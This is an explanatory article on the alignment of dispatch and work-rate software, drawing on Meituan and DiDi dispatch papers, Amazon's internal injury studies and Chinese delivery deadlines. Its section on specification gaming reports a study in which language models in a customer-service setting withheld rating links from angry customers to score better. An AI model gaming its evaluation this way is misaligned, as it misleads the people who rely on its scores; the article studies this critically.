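# Alignment of central controllers that direct fleets of machines and workers

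## What a central controller does, and what it means for one to be aligned

A central controller is software that repeatedly assigns tasks, routes, prices or output levels to many machines or people from one place. Controllers determine which warehouse worker picks which item, which courier carries which meal, what fare a driver sees, where a driverless taxi waits and which power plants run. A controller's operator is the company or public body that runs it and sets its goals. Most controllers do only one job, such as dispatching couriers, but they do it on a very large scale. *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispatch software of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that then had more than five million active couriers and delivered over 60 million orders a day.

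In AI research, alignment means how closely the goals a system pursues match the goals people want it to pursue. A central controller's alignment depends on how it reaches its decisions, what its operator told it to optimise, and whose wishes count.

### The control cycle

Controllers work in rounds. Meituan's runs one every 30 seconds in each city. The software first collects new orders and the position and workload of every available courier. Then, for each courier who might take an order, it predicts the route that person would ride with the extra stops. It scores the possible pairings on measures such as how late the meal would be and how much distance it would add, then chooses assignments for the whole city and sends them out. All this has to finish in under ten seconds because the couriers keep moving during the calculation.

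Measuring and updating complete the cycle. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely by staff of the ride-hailing company DiDi, describes how this works in a dispatch round. After the software offers each chosen trip to a driver, it records whether the driver answered, whether either side cancelled and whether the trip took place. The paper's new dispatch model learns from the completed trips. Each round also changes where the next one starts, because a courier sent across town at noon is no longer near the restaurant a minute later.

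Human managers can intervene to varying degrees. Wood (2024) notes in *Algorithmic Management* that in most of the workplaces studied, managers still step in when the system prompts them. Ride-hailing platforms are a rare example of software that runs without managers.

### Choosing who does what

The choice of assignments has a standard mathematical form. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of giving task $j$ to worker $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ equal 1 if worker $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 if not. The controller looks for the values of $x_{ij}$ that

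$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_{i} x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every task } j, \qquad \sum_{j} x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every worker } i.$$

The sum in the first line is the objective, which the controller minimises or maximises. The second line contains constraints, which are limits the controller may not break, even to improve the objective. Here they require that every task goes to exactly one worker and that no worker gets more than one task. *Triple-BERT* (2025), a study of ride-sharing, uses almost the same program, except that it maximises a value and may leave an order unassigned. *The Value of Patience in Online Grocery Shopping* (2025) matches delivery vehicles to orders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best matching without trying every combination. Power-grid dispatch also has an objective and explicit constraints, including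 the capacity of each power line.

An example with two couriers and two orders shows why the total time matters. Courier A needs 4 minutes for order 1 and 5 for order 2, while courier B needs 5 and 12. A dispatcher who takes the nearest match first gives order 1 to A, which leaves B with the 12-minute trip and makes the total 16 minutes. Swapping the orders cuts the total to 10, because A takes one minute longer and B saves seven.

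Meituan's first automatic dispatcher assigned orders greedily, one after another, and service got much worse as volume grew. The company moved to assigning orders in batches within a district, and then to assigning them across a whole city. Liang and colleagues report that since the citywide system arrived in 2019, average delivery time has fallen by 21% and the distance a courier travels per order by 24%. These are before-and-after figures from the company's own staff, and the matching method may account for only part of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues replaced DiDi's optimal matching with a greedy rule in simulations of three cities, the share of requests that ended in a completed ride fell by only 1.3% to 2.4%, and pick-ups became slightly quicker.

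Real dispatch is also more complicated than the formula. A Meituan courier may carry five orders at the lunchtime peak, and the cost of delivering them together is not the sum of their separate costs, so the software has to use good approximate solutions.

### What the objective leaves out

Now suppose courier A's route to order 2 crosses a dangerous junction, and the operator, if asked, would count the risk as equal to 8 minutes.

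| Plan | Minutes | Minutes plus safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| A takes order 1, B takes order 2 | 16 | 16 |
| A takes order 2, B takes order 1 | 10 | 18 |

The greedy plan is now better, as it would be for any safety cost above 6. A controller whose costs contain only minutes will keep sending A through the junction, and its measurements will confirm the choice, because the log shows the 10 minutes it predicted. If A falls, the log records a late order. A faster solver or a better forecast of travel times would not help, since neither accounts for danger.

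The operator could fix this by adding a penalty of 8 to the cost of the pairing, or by adding a constraint that forbids it. A large enough saving can outweigh the penalty. If B needed 20 minutes for order 2 instead of 12, the safe plan would have a cost of 24 and the dangerous one 18, so the controller would send A to the junction after all. The constraint would prevent the pairing in both cases. Designers often prefer penalties because a problem with too many hard limits may have no solution. In *Marginal-Cost Clustering for Courier Dispatch* (2026), for example, delivery windows are soft, so a bad grouping of orders raises the cost but is never forbidden. That seems reasonable for a late dinner, but much less so for a speed limit or a maximum shift.

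Minutes are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the operator or society wants. Items picked per hour are a proxy for useful work, and star ratings are a proxy for good driving. Most controllers combine several proxies. Meituan's software weights the interests of customers, merchants, couriers and the company and combines them into a single score. Liang and colleagues call the search for good weights laborious and write that theory offers little guidance. Liu and colleagues describe DiDi's measure of a good assignment as including answered offers, cancellations, completed trips, pick-up time and revenue, but do not mention fatigue or road danger.

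In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a machine that optimises an incomplete proxy for a long time. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the machine's objective includes only some. They proved that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the machine can give up a little of it to gain a little of an attribute in the objective.

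One example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell has four attributes whose squares may add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 of each. A machine that maximises only two of them ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, a total of 14.1. Under further conditions, including that a neglected attribute can fall far enough, the loss has no limit. Real controllers stop well short of this because laws, physical limits and workers who refuse constrain them, and because nobody optimises completely. But a dispatch controller is still under pressure to sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that, at least in theory, people can remedy the problem by revising the objective at regular intervals as they see its effects.

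### Aligned with what, and with whom

The courier example contains three different failures, and each belongs to a separate question about alignment.

*Does the controller carry out its stated objective?* The greedy dispatcher does not, because its objective is to minimise minutes and it returns 16 when 10 was possible. Better engineering fixes this kind of failure, and the operator has good reason to pay for it.

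*Does the objective match what the operator wants?* If the operator cares about the junction but forgot to include it in the objective, the software works perfectly but its instructions are wrong. AI researchers often call this a problem of outer alignment. They call it a problem of inner alignment, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) explains, when the objective is sound but the system's behaviour departs from it.

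*Do the operator's goals respect the public and the people the controller directs?* An operator may know that the junction is dangerous and still leave it out of the objective because faster deliveries make more money. The software and its objective then both match what the operator wants, while the courier bears the risk.

These questions adapt a scheme from *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), which uses "direct alignment" for a system that serves its operator's goals and "social alignment" for one that takes into account everybody it affects. In one of its examples, a developer removes race from the data behind a hiring program, but the program reconstructs it from names and addresses. Direct alignment has failed because the developer didn't want this result. In another, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement, learns that it is polarising its users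 and changes nothing. Social alignment has failed here, even though the system does exactly what its developer wants.

Whether the operator forgot a junction or ignored it matters for remedies, but it can be hard to tell from outside because the courier's phone shows the same assignment either way. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the operator knew, what it measured and what it did after the first complaint.

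When a controller directs people, researchers call this algorithmic management. *Working with Machines*, a study of Uber and Lyft drivers by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), introduced the term for software that takes over a manager's functions and the company rules that support that software. According to Wood, a 2020 review by Kellogg and colleagues helped extend the term from platforms to ordinary workplaces.

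Many harms in this field come from targets that people chose, so they are not evidence that software has aims of its own. In Benlian, Wiener and Cram's *Algorithmic Management*, which grew out of a 2022 panel discussion, the information-systems researcher Alexander Maedche says the main problem is platform companies' exploitative strategies, which they encode in opaque systems. The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) similarly argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can satisfy every data-protection rule and still impose unreasonable targets. The software is still not a neutral tool. Maedche also observes that human managers often fail to act on their data, sometimes because the decision is unpleasant, and that automation closes this gap. Operators once needed supervisors to enforce harsh targets, and some supervisors would have hesitated.

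### Gaming, malfunction and feedback

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a well-known case in which a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points drove in small circles collecting bonuses, because this scored more points than finishing the race. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation. By that test, the forgotten junction counts as specification gaming but the ignored one does not, since an operator who accepts the risk for speed is getting the intended result.

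Their own experiments concern language models, whose behaviour comes from training and is harder to infer from a written formula. In one of eight settings, a model handled customer service and was told to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The model counted as gaming the task if it withheld the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. Every leading model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings.

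Controllers are also open to gaming by participants, in which people or firms under a controller exploit its rules through how they behave or what data they give it. Some of the drivers Lee and colleagues studied wanted a break without losing a promotional hourly payment, which required them to stay logged in. They knew the software sent requests to the nearest car, so they parked between other drivers and received none. The dispatch program worked as its designers intended, and the weakness was a rule that used time logged in as a proxy for availability.

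Plain malfunction is different from both. A program that crashes, times out or returns garbled output scores badly on its objective, so the operator's ordinary monitoring has a good chance of catching it. DiDi's engineers planned for such faults by having dispatch fall back automatically to the older system. Ordinary monitoring doesn't flag a controller or driver that is gaming a measure, because the measure looks fine.

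Measurements can also mislead when there is a feedback loop, in which a controller's decisions change the behaviour from which it then learns or sets its next targets. Sometimes the loop only narrows what the controller can observe. DiDi's logs contain no outcome for a pairing that the software never offered, much as a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Liu and colleagues argue that their model can apply patterns from completed trips to similar pairings it has not tried, and their live tests did raise completed rides, but the outcomes of pairings that were never offered remain unknown.

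In other cases people adapt to the prediction itself. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review the research on this effect, which measures a model's error as

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's settings, $\ell$ is its error on a case $z$, and $D(\theta)$ is the data the world produces when a model with those settings is in use. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, but here they depend on the model, so there are two ways to make the error small. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls these learning, in which a platform discovers how people behave, and steering, in which it pushes them towards behaving as it predicted. If a dispatcher forecasts a 25-minute delivery and makes that the deadline, the forecast may be right because the rider hurried. The fast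 trip then enters the data used to set the next deadline, which is how delivery times in China came to shrink. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that accurate predictions are always possible when predictions affect outcomes, and that they are often undesirable. An operator who checks only whether deliveries arrive at the predicted time will not notice a problem.

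## Amazon's warehouses: work rates, robots and injuries

Amazon runs more than 1,000 warehouses in the United States, with over 740,000 workers. In the robotic warehouses, software sends shelves of goods to workers at fixed workstations and times how long they spend on each item. Amazon has studied how the pace of work affects them, and some of those studies are now public.

Most of these internal studies became public through *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), the report of an 18-month investigation by the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP). The committee's majority staff, who work for its chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote the report, which does not represent the views of every member. They interviewed 135 of the nearly 500 workers who answered a call for information. Amazon produced 285 documents and no emails. Its spokesperson Kelly Nantel dismissed the findings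 as a mix of old documents and unverifiable anecdotes in *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, a news story republished by Sanders's office. The interviewees were volunteers and may well have had worse experiences than most workers. The internal studies are stronger evidence because Amazon's own analysts wrote them for its managers.

### How the software times the work

A picker in a robotic warehouse takes items out of tall storage units, called pods, and puts them in bins for packing. Robots bring the pods to the workstation, often one right after another, so the robots' schedule partly sets the picker's pace. A stower fills the pods with new stock.

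Amazon calls the number of items a worker handles per hour the "rate". Workers told the committee they were expected to stow up to 350 items an hour or pick up to 450. At one packing machine the expected rate was 600, or one envelope every six seconds for a ten-hour shift. Fairwork (2025), a project that studies working conditions, describes a similar system in Britain, where an algorithm sets each worker's rate.

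The software also records "takt time", the seconds between one scan and the next. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including time lost to toilet trips and machine faults. An average of 13 seconds means 277 scans an hour. If the worker spends five minutes of that hour in the toilet, they have to scan every 12 seconds for the rest of it to keep up.

Amazon records longer gaps as "unknown idle time". It told the committee that this accrues when a worker has been logged off for a total of at least 30 minutes without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. Once idle time passes an hour in a shift, it becomes "time off task". Managers can excuse some of this time. In December 2023 an employee with 48 minutes of idle time explained that he had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning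 for the other 34.

This was human review, in that a person with authority to change the outcome reconsidered what the software had flagged. But the managers also have targets. At several sites they must speak to the slowest workers every shift, and when a site misses its goals they must explain why to regional leaders. One junior manager told the committee's staff that she was uncomfortable pushing someone who might be having a bad day, but that her superiors had told her this was her job.

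Each week, Amazon compares the speed of people who do the same work at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal. Amazon says the system covers only a minority of fulfilment-centre workers, excludes anyone with less than 160 hours on the job and leads to very few dismissals.

A ranking like this can create a feedback loop. If 100 pickers all work 10% faster, five of them are still the slowest 5%, so the speed a worker needs to avoid discipline rises as coworkers speed up to avoid it too. In 2020 a second condition would have weakened this loop, because Amazon's system flagged only people working at half the expected rate or less. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applies.

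Amazon has said repeatedly that it has no "fixed quotas", which is true in the narrow sense that expected rates vary with the site, job and season. But one worker's photograph shows a whiteboard listing hourly rates for packers, and stowers at one site were expected to know that their rate was 250 and their takt time 12 seconds, according to the software managers use to check on them.

### Keeping the robots moving

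The robots also need a controller to keep them from blocking one another. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, presents a family of AI models meant to help plan and coordinate large fleets. The engineers trained the models on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots, then tested how well the models predicted what a fleet would do next.

The engineers compared four designs. One focuses on a single robot and its neighbours, and another relates the robots to the layout of the floor. A third represents the whole fleet as an image with several layers of information, and the fourth represents the floor as a network of connected points. Two of the designs continued to benefit from extra data as the engineers enlarged them.

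These tests cover only the prediction of robots' behavior, so they don't show how smoother traffic affects pickers. A better traffic controller could make pickers' work harder by removing the few seconds of rest they get when robots jam. In 2022, three years before the paper, Amazon's safety analysts had proposed adding such pauses.

The robot system protects people who walk onto its floor. Fortune (2019) described an employee who wore a lit belt when she went in to clear jams and pick up fallen items. The belt made the nearest robots stop at once, and others slowed down or changed course. It acts as a constraint on the robots' controller. Pickers at workstations a few metres away have no equivalent protection against repeating the same movement thousands of times a week.

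Amazon has also begun to give warehouse managers general AI tools. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), an article on the company's website, describes Project Eluna as an AI agent that helps the people running a warehouse make better-informed decisions. The article also introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robotic arms. Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay by February 2026.

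### Project Soteria

Project Soteria's documents record what Amazon's analysts found and how its leaders responded, which helps show whether the company overlooked a danger or accepted it.

In the first months of the pandemic, Amazon's injury rate fell 40% below its 2019 level, and the company set up Soteria to find out why. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. They tested 42 variables, including order volumes, the weight people lifted, warnings and time off.

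They found that injuries rose with the number of items a person handled per hour and with the total weight lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. Workers were 15% less likely to report an injury for each additional 15 hours of flexible time off.

In March 2020, Amazon had stopped issuing automatic warnings for slow work and had allowed unlimited unpaid leave until May. Soteria's team asked to keep the pause on warnings and to give workers more time off. Senior leaders refused both requests. According to the team's report of August 2020, the leaders wanted proposals that would make the work safer without slowing it down or making deliveries late.

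The committee treats this as proof that Amazon put speed above safety. Amazon disputes the Soteria analysis, calling it preliminary, outdated and inaccurate in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) and "analytically unsound" in a statement on its own website. But the August 2020 report attributes the refusal to lost productivity and doesn't mention faulty statistics. The committee also found no sign that Amazon's leaders doubted the method at the time.

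The team then changed its question and looked for the highest rate that Amazon could demand while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. It called this the "injury-productivity trade-off". Safety was now a constraint, and how well it protected workers depended on where the threshold was set. The team's "maximum achievable rate" was the fastest pace that would not increase injuries, so a company operating at exactly that rate would have as many injuries as before.

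The analysis put that pace at 341 items an hour for pickers, up from 282. To reach it without more injuries, Amazon would have had to increase unpaid time off more than sixfold and fill every vacant position. It would also have had to issue far more warnings, which the same report had linked to injuries. The committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

Later proposals were more practical. From April to June 2021, the team tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State, moving pickers to another task for at least a quarter of the shift. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, joints and nerves) fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 at first but ended the trial higher than it began. Amazon says it has since introduced some job rotation, though the committee could not confirm a connection with the trial.

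Soteria's analysts also proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a new pod reached a workstation. By then, Amazon's head of workplace safety had asked a second team, Core AI, to audit the analysts' work.

### The second team and "frailty"

Core AI, a group of economists, engineers and scientists, reanalysed Soteria's data for May 2020 to March 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion, that faster workers were injured less often. People who averaged 250 items an hour had roughly half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. The team hypothesised that workers differ in "frailty", which it defined as an "intrinsic likelihood of injury", and that frailer workers also tend to be slower. It recommended stopping the planned trial of longer gaps between pods, and Amazon did so.

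Core AI's own report lists reasons for caution. Its data could not follow one person over time, so a worker who slowed down because of an injured shoulder would count as a slow worker who got injured. One man told the committee he had gone from 212 picks an hour to 55 after hurting his shoulder. Core AI also lacked the rates Amazon expected of workers. It acknowledged that workers with high targets might rush and injure themselves more often, which its analysis would not have shown.

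Some of these problems also affect Soteria. A worker in pain may slow down, receive a warning and then report an injury, which would make the warning look like the cause. So much else changed in early 2020 that the fall in injuries is hard to credit to any one policy. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, similarly testified that Soteria had not dealt adequately with confounding factors.

A third internal analysis, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team in 2022, found that productivity and injuries were strongly correlated in robotic warehouses for smaller items, but weakly or not at all in several other kinds of sites. An Amazon witness criticised the analysis for ignoring differences in how long people had worked at the sites.

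Amazon could have distinguished between these explanations with a trial that added the gap at randomly chosen workstations and compared injuries there with injuries at the others. If frailty were the whole explanation, the gap would have made no difference. Amazon cancelled the trial, and so gave up the evidence that could have vindicated Core AI. It instead tested more frequent safety meetings for new workers, and reported fewer musculoskeletal injuries among them.

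### Elderwand's limit

Around 2021 another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many picks a person's lower back could tolerate. The team put the upper limit at 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker was doing 2,398 a shift, and at some sites people passed 3,000.

The committee reports an estimate that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The limit would also cut picks by 19.1%, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the figure may be the reduction in movements rather than in injuries. Elderwand also found that each additional 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, the limit would lower the average picker's risk by only 3% or 4%, and by more at the fastest sites.

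The team proposed enforcing the limit through the software that assigns work. Amazon's workstations already showed an hourly 30-second prompt to stretch or breathe, but it had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal injuries, according to an internal document. Under the new plan, the software would track each picker's pace and withhold the next task from anyone working too fast until they had taken a break.

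Amazon approved a small preliminary trial to check for disruption to operations, but it was too small to measure injuries. The company's lawyers later told the committee that the tool did not work. They cited a witness who said it could not enforce the limit for technical reasons, and said Amazon had chosen other ways to reduce the strain. That account of the software may be fair, but it doesn't explain why Amazon could not have lowered the rates it expected. Pickers told the committee in 2023 that they were still expected to do 350 items an hour or more.

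### Which injuries, and compared with whom

US employers must record injuries that need more than first aid, or that lead to time off or lighter duties. Amazon recorded 6.54 such injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, a rate that may or may not be high depending on the comparison.

| Comparison group, 2023 | Amazon | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| All US warehouses | 6.54 | 4.8 |
| US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers | 6.54 | 5.4 |
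| Courier and express delivery | 6.3 | 9.7 |

The committee prefers the comparison in the first row, while Amazon has compared itself with large warehouses. Only 168 of the 419 Amazon warehouses in the data are that large, but they employ nearly 80% of all workers in warehouses of that size, so Amazon is largely comparing itself with itself. When the committee removed Amazon from the national figures, Amazon's injury rate was nearly double that of the remaining warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

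The third row comes from Amazon, which uses it to reject the claim that its sites are uniquely dangerous. The argument is reasonable for the company's transport operations, but the row provides little evidence about picking and stowing.

The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year. Amazon says that its recordable rate fell by 30% between 2019 and 2023, and the committee accepts that it fell. But the 2019 rate was 24% higher than the 2017 rate, and the improvement from 2017 to 2023 is only about 10%.

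Amazon also argues that speed can't be the cause of injuries, because injuries fell while deliveries got faster. In remarks quoted by Independent Women (2024), an advocacy group that defended the company, Amazon says deliveries got faster because it stored goods closer to customers and cut out steps. This is plausible, since a parcel that starts nearer can arrive sooner even if nobody picks it faster. Delivery times are therefore a poor guide to the pace at a workstation, which is what Soteria and Elderwand studied.

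Pressure seems to contribute to injuries when demand peaks. An interim report by the Senate HELP Committee found that during Amazon's 2019 Prime Day sale, the company recorded over 10 injuries per 100 workers, more than double the industry average. *Fulfillment Centers* (2024), by the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, reports 46.5 compensated claims for musculoskeletal disorders per 1,000 full-time workers in robotic and automated fulfilment centres, compared with 4.4 across all industries in the state.

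George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, who used yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. They estimated that severe injuries, which cause people to miss work, were about 40% lower with robotic automation, while non-severe injuries, such as strains that put someone on lighter duties, were about 77% higher.

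The study's explanation is consistent with the work, since robots take over the long walks and heavy lifting while the remaining workers repeat fewer kinds of movement at a faster pace. But the study shows only an association across warehouses. It does not follow individual workers, and Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses to automate. Whether an injury counts as "severe" also depends partly on the employer. If robotic sites found light work for injured people more readily, the same sprain would be recorded as "non-severe" there even if the work were no safer.

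Earlier investigations found higher rates of serious injury at Amazon's robotic warehouses. The news organisation Reveal found that serious injuries were 50% more common there between 2016 and 2019, according to Engadget. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, cites a union-backed group's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54% above the comparison rate. These findings may conflict with the academic study partly because of how injuries are classified. A count of "serious" injuries that includes light-duty cases would include many that the study calls non-severe.

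Based on the academic estimates, a company that tracked only lost-time injuries would conclude that robots had made its warehouses 40% safer. But total injuries could rise or fall, depending on the initial mix. Suppose a warehouse without robots has four severe (lost-time) and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers. Applying the estimates gives 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe, so the total rises from 8 to 9.5. If it started with six severe and two non-severe, the total would fall from 8 to 7.1. Judging which outcome is better requires counting both kinds of injury and deciding how many non-severe injuries are as bad as one severe injury.

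Even the combined count includes only recorded injuries. The committee alleges that first-aid staff in Amazon's warehouses delay sending injured workers to outside doctors, which can keep an injury off the official list. According to the story from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, Amazon's spokesperson said there was "zero truth" in the claim that the company systematically under-reports injuries.

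### Workers, managers and the numbers

People whose work is measured learn which things are counted. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) study how warehouse workers experience algorithmic management. They treat the tricks workers use against tracking systems as "work games", ways of getting by within rules the workers did not write.

Some shortcuts harm the people who take them. Workers told the committee that they skipped the ladder or lifted heavy items without a colleague's help because the safe method would have made them miss their rate. They are ranked weekly on their rate, not on how well they follow the safety manual. Other workers kept their own records, one in a notebook and another with a timer on a watch, so that they could answer questions about idle time days later.

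Many Amazon warehouse workstations have computer games in which workers advance by handling items faster, with a leaderboard of colleagues. Managers received reports from an internal checking system that people who played the games became 20% more productive over time. Some sites also gave prizes for speed, although company policy forbids rewards for working faster.

Managers also adapted when Amazon paused warnings for slow work in 2020. Its analysts noticed that managers issued more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. Managers were still under pressure to discipline people, so they used the grounds that remained.

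A newer system, Full Facility Load Balancing, has produced a similar struggle over staffing. Business Insider revealed in June 2026 that Amazon was testing the software. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarises that report, the program rechecks staffing about every three minutes and identifies people to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Amazon's planning documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the projected savings come from paying for fewer hours of work. Amazon says the figures came from hypothetical models and that managers remain in charge.

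Many managers have ignored the advice. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports their complaint that the software does not account for conditions on the floor and overreacts to brief slowdowns. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a longer account of the same Business Insider investigation by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that some managers wanted to keep extra people in their own areas. Internal documents describe sites that were overstaffed, hid hours by editing time records and used loopholes to avoid the rules.

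Amazon's planners concluded that advice was not enough and made enforcement their goal for 2026. One document argues that Amazon cannot really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. Amazon says that the report's premise is wrong, that the tests involve a small number of US warehouses, and that the problems were isolated observations from an early stage.

The planners are right that when managers ignore a recommendation, nobody learns whether it would have worked. But always enforcing the recommendations would prevent Amazon from learning what the managers would have done better. Enforcing them on randomly chosen shifts and letting managers decide on the others would answer both questions, provided that Amazon compared injuries as well as hours.

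The same software reviews everyone's position every three minutes, so it could also count each picker's movements and send that person to a different job before they reached 1,940, which Elderwand's software could not do. The rotation trial in Washington suggests this might halve musculoskeletal injuries with little lasting loss of speed. If the software moved people only to save hours, it might reduce injuries by accident, or it might send a tired picker to another job that strains the same shoulder.

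### Quota laws

US states have mostly tried to regulate the pace of work by making employers disclose it. California's AB 701, in force since 2022, and New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, enacted in December 2022, require warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what quotas they must meet and what may happen if they don't. They also forbid quotas that would keep workers from using the toilet or following safety rules. By December 2024 four states had laws requiring such disclosure, and the committee recommended a federal version that would also require regulators to write a standard on repetitive strain.

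In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its quotas. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas, and it has disputed how states define the term. The dispute shows a weakness in requiring employers to disclose quotas. Workers can lose their jobs for missing a fixed quota, such as 250 items an hour, or for being among the slowest 5%, but in the second case the employer can't say what rate they had to meet until the week is over.

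Disclosing quotas also does not change the pace of work unless a quota is shown to break another rule. China's food-delivery platforms have tried a more direct remedy by removing fines for late orders, so workers lose less by slowing down. Soteria's proposal to keep the pause on speed warnings would have worked similarly.

In 2021 and 2022, Washington State issued Amazon four citations for unsafe conditions related to physical strain. Amazon appealed, and a judge dismissed the citations in July 2024. Amazon cites that ruling as evidence that its expectations of workers are safe, while the state said it planned to appeal. Federal inspectors have also recommended fewer repetitions and longer rests at several Amazon warehouses, but they can threaten only small fines. The maximum federal penalty for a serious violation was just over $16,000 in 2024, and the proposed penalties for more than 50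 violations at Amazon over two years came to less than $300,000.

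## Food delivery in China: deadlines that shrank as riders sped up

China's food-delivery platforms give every order its own deadline, whereas Amazon judges its pickers by their pace over a shift or a week. Software calculates each deadline partly from how long riders took on earlier trips. Meituan and Ele.me together held almost 98% of the market in 2022, according to Sheehan and Du's *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (2022). Ele.me belongs to Alibaba and now operates as Taobao Flash Sale. For years, riders on both platforms lost part of their pay when they missed a deadline.

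In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published a six-month investigation into how those deadlines affected riders. Chuang (2020), a group that writes about China, translated it as *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*. Renwu's reporters met about 30 riders and also spoke to station managers, traffic police and sociologists. The platforms' algorithm teams refused to talk to them, so outsiders know about the software mostly from riders' experience and the companies' technical publications.

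### From order to deadline

Delivery time runs from when the customer places the order to when the rider hands it over. The paper *STTM* (2024) describes how Ele.me used a neural network to predict this whole interval. Meituan built a separate model of how long restaurants take to cook, and its engineers also studied how quickly riders get up and down tall buildings. One of Meituan's senior algorithm experts acknowledged that cooking times remained hard to predict, and when a kitchen ran late, the rider had to make up the time.

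Much of the data comes from the riders. Synced's *Meituan Drives Instant Food Delivery With AI Super Brain* (2019) explains that Meituan tracked their movements, recorded how long each order took and fitted a statistical model to the results. A newer Meituan model, described in *MRGRP* (2025), was trained on 10 million courier routes. Using its predicted routes reduced the average error in predicted arrival times by about 15%. A prediction can score perfectly on that measure even if the rider ran red lights to arrive on time.

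The software usually gives a rider three to five orders at once. Five orders mean ten stops, which can be sequenced in $10!/2^5 = 113{,}400$ ways because the rider has to collect each meal before delivering it. *Data-Driven Optimization for Meal Delivery* (2025), which uses Meituan's data in a simulation, trains a dispatcher to account for how each assignment affects later orders as well as the current one.

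Bundling also spreads one restaurant's delay to the other orders. Riders interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) could report a slow restaurant up to twice and get six extra minutes each time, but only for that restaurant's order. A rider who waited 12 minutes while carrying four other meals could get 12 extra minutes for the late order but none for the other four.

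Some deadlines were calculated from routes that were illegal to ride. A video blogger who worked briefly for Meituan found that its navigation gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic. The time estimate used the shortest route even when most of it went the wrong way. Another rider sent Renwu a screenshot of a route that ran against traffic for nearly two kilometres.

Customers and riders saw different delivery times. In one case the customer's phone showed an expected arrival at 19:12, while the rider's deadline was 19:45. Riders could therefore arrive before their deadline and still get an angry call from the customer.

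In heavy rain the software sometimes could not handle the orders, so station managers assigned them by hand. Meituan's system stopped sending orders to anyone who already had 12, but managers could exceed that limit, and one manager said a rider could end up with as many as 26. An Ele.me manager told Renwu that managers stepped in to make every rider work as fast as possible.

### How a deadline falls

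A former Meituan station manager recalled that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery took 10 minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

Part-time riders who were even a minute late lost half their fee. Riders attached to a station lost a little on every order once their on-time rate fell below 98%, and twice as much below 97%. Many ran red lights or rode against traffic to avoid these penalties. One Shanghai rider estimated that riding the wrong way saved him five minutes on a delivery. Another estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could complete in a day.

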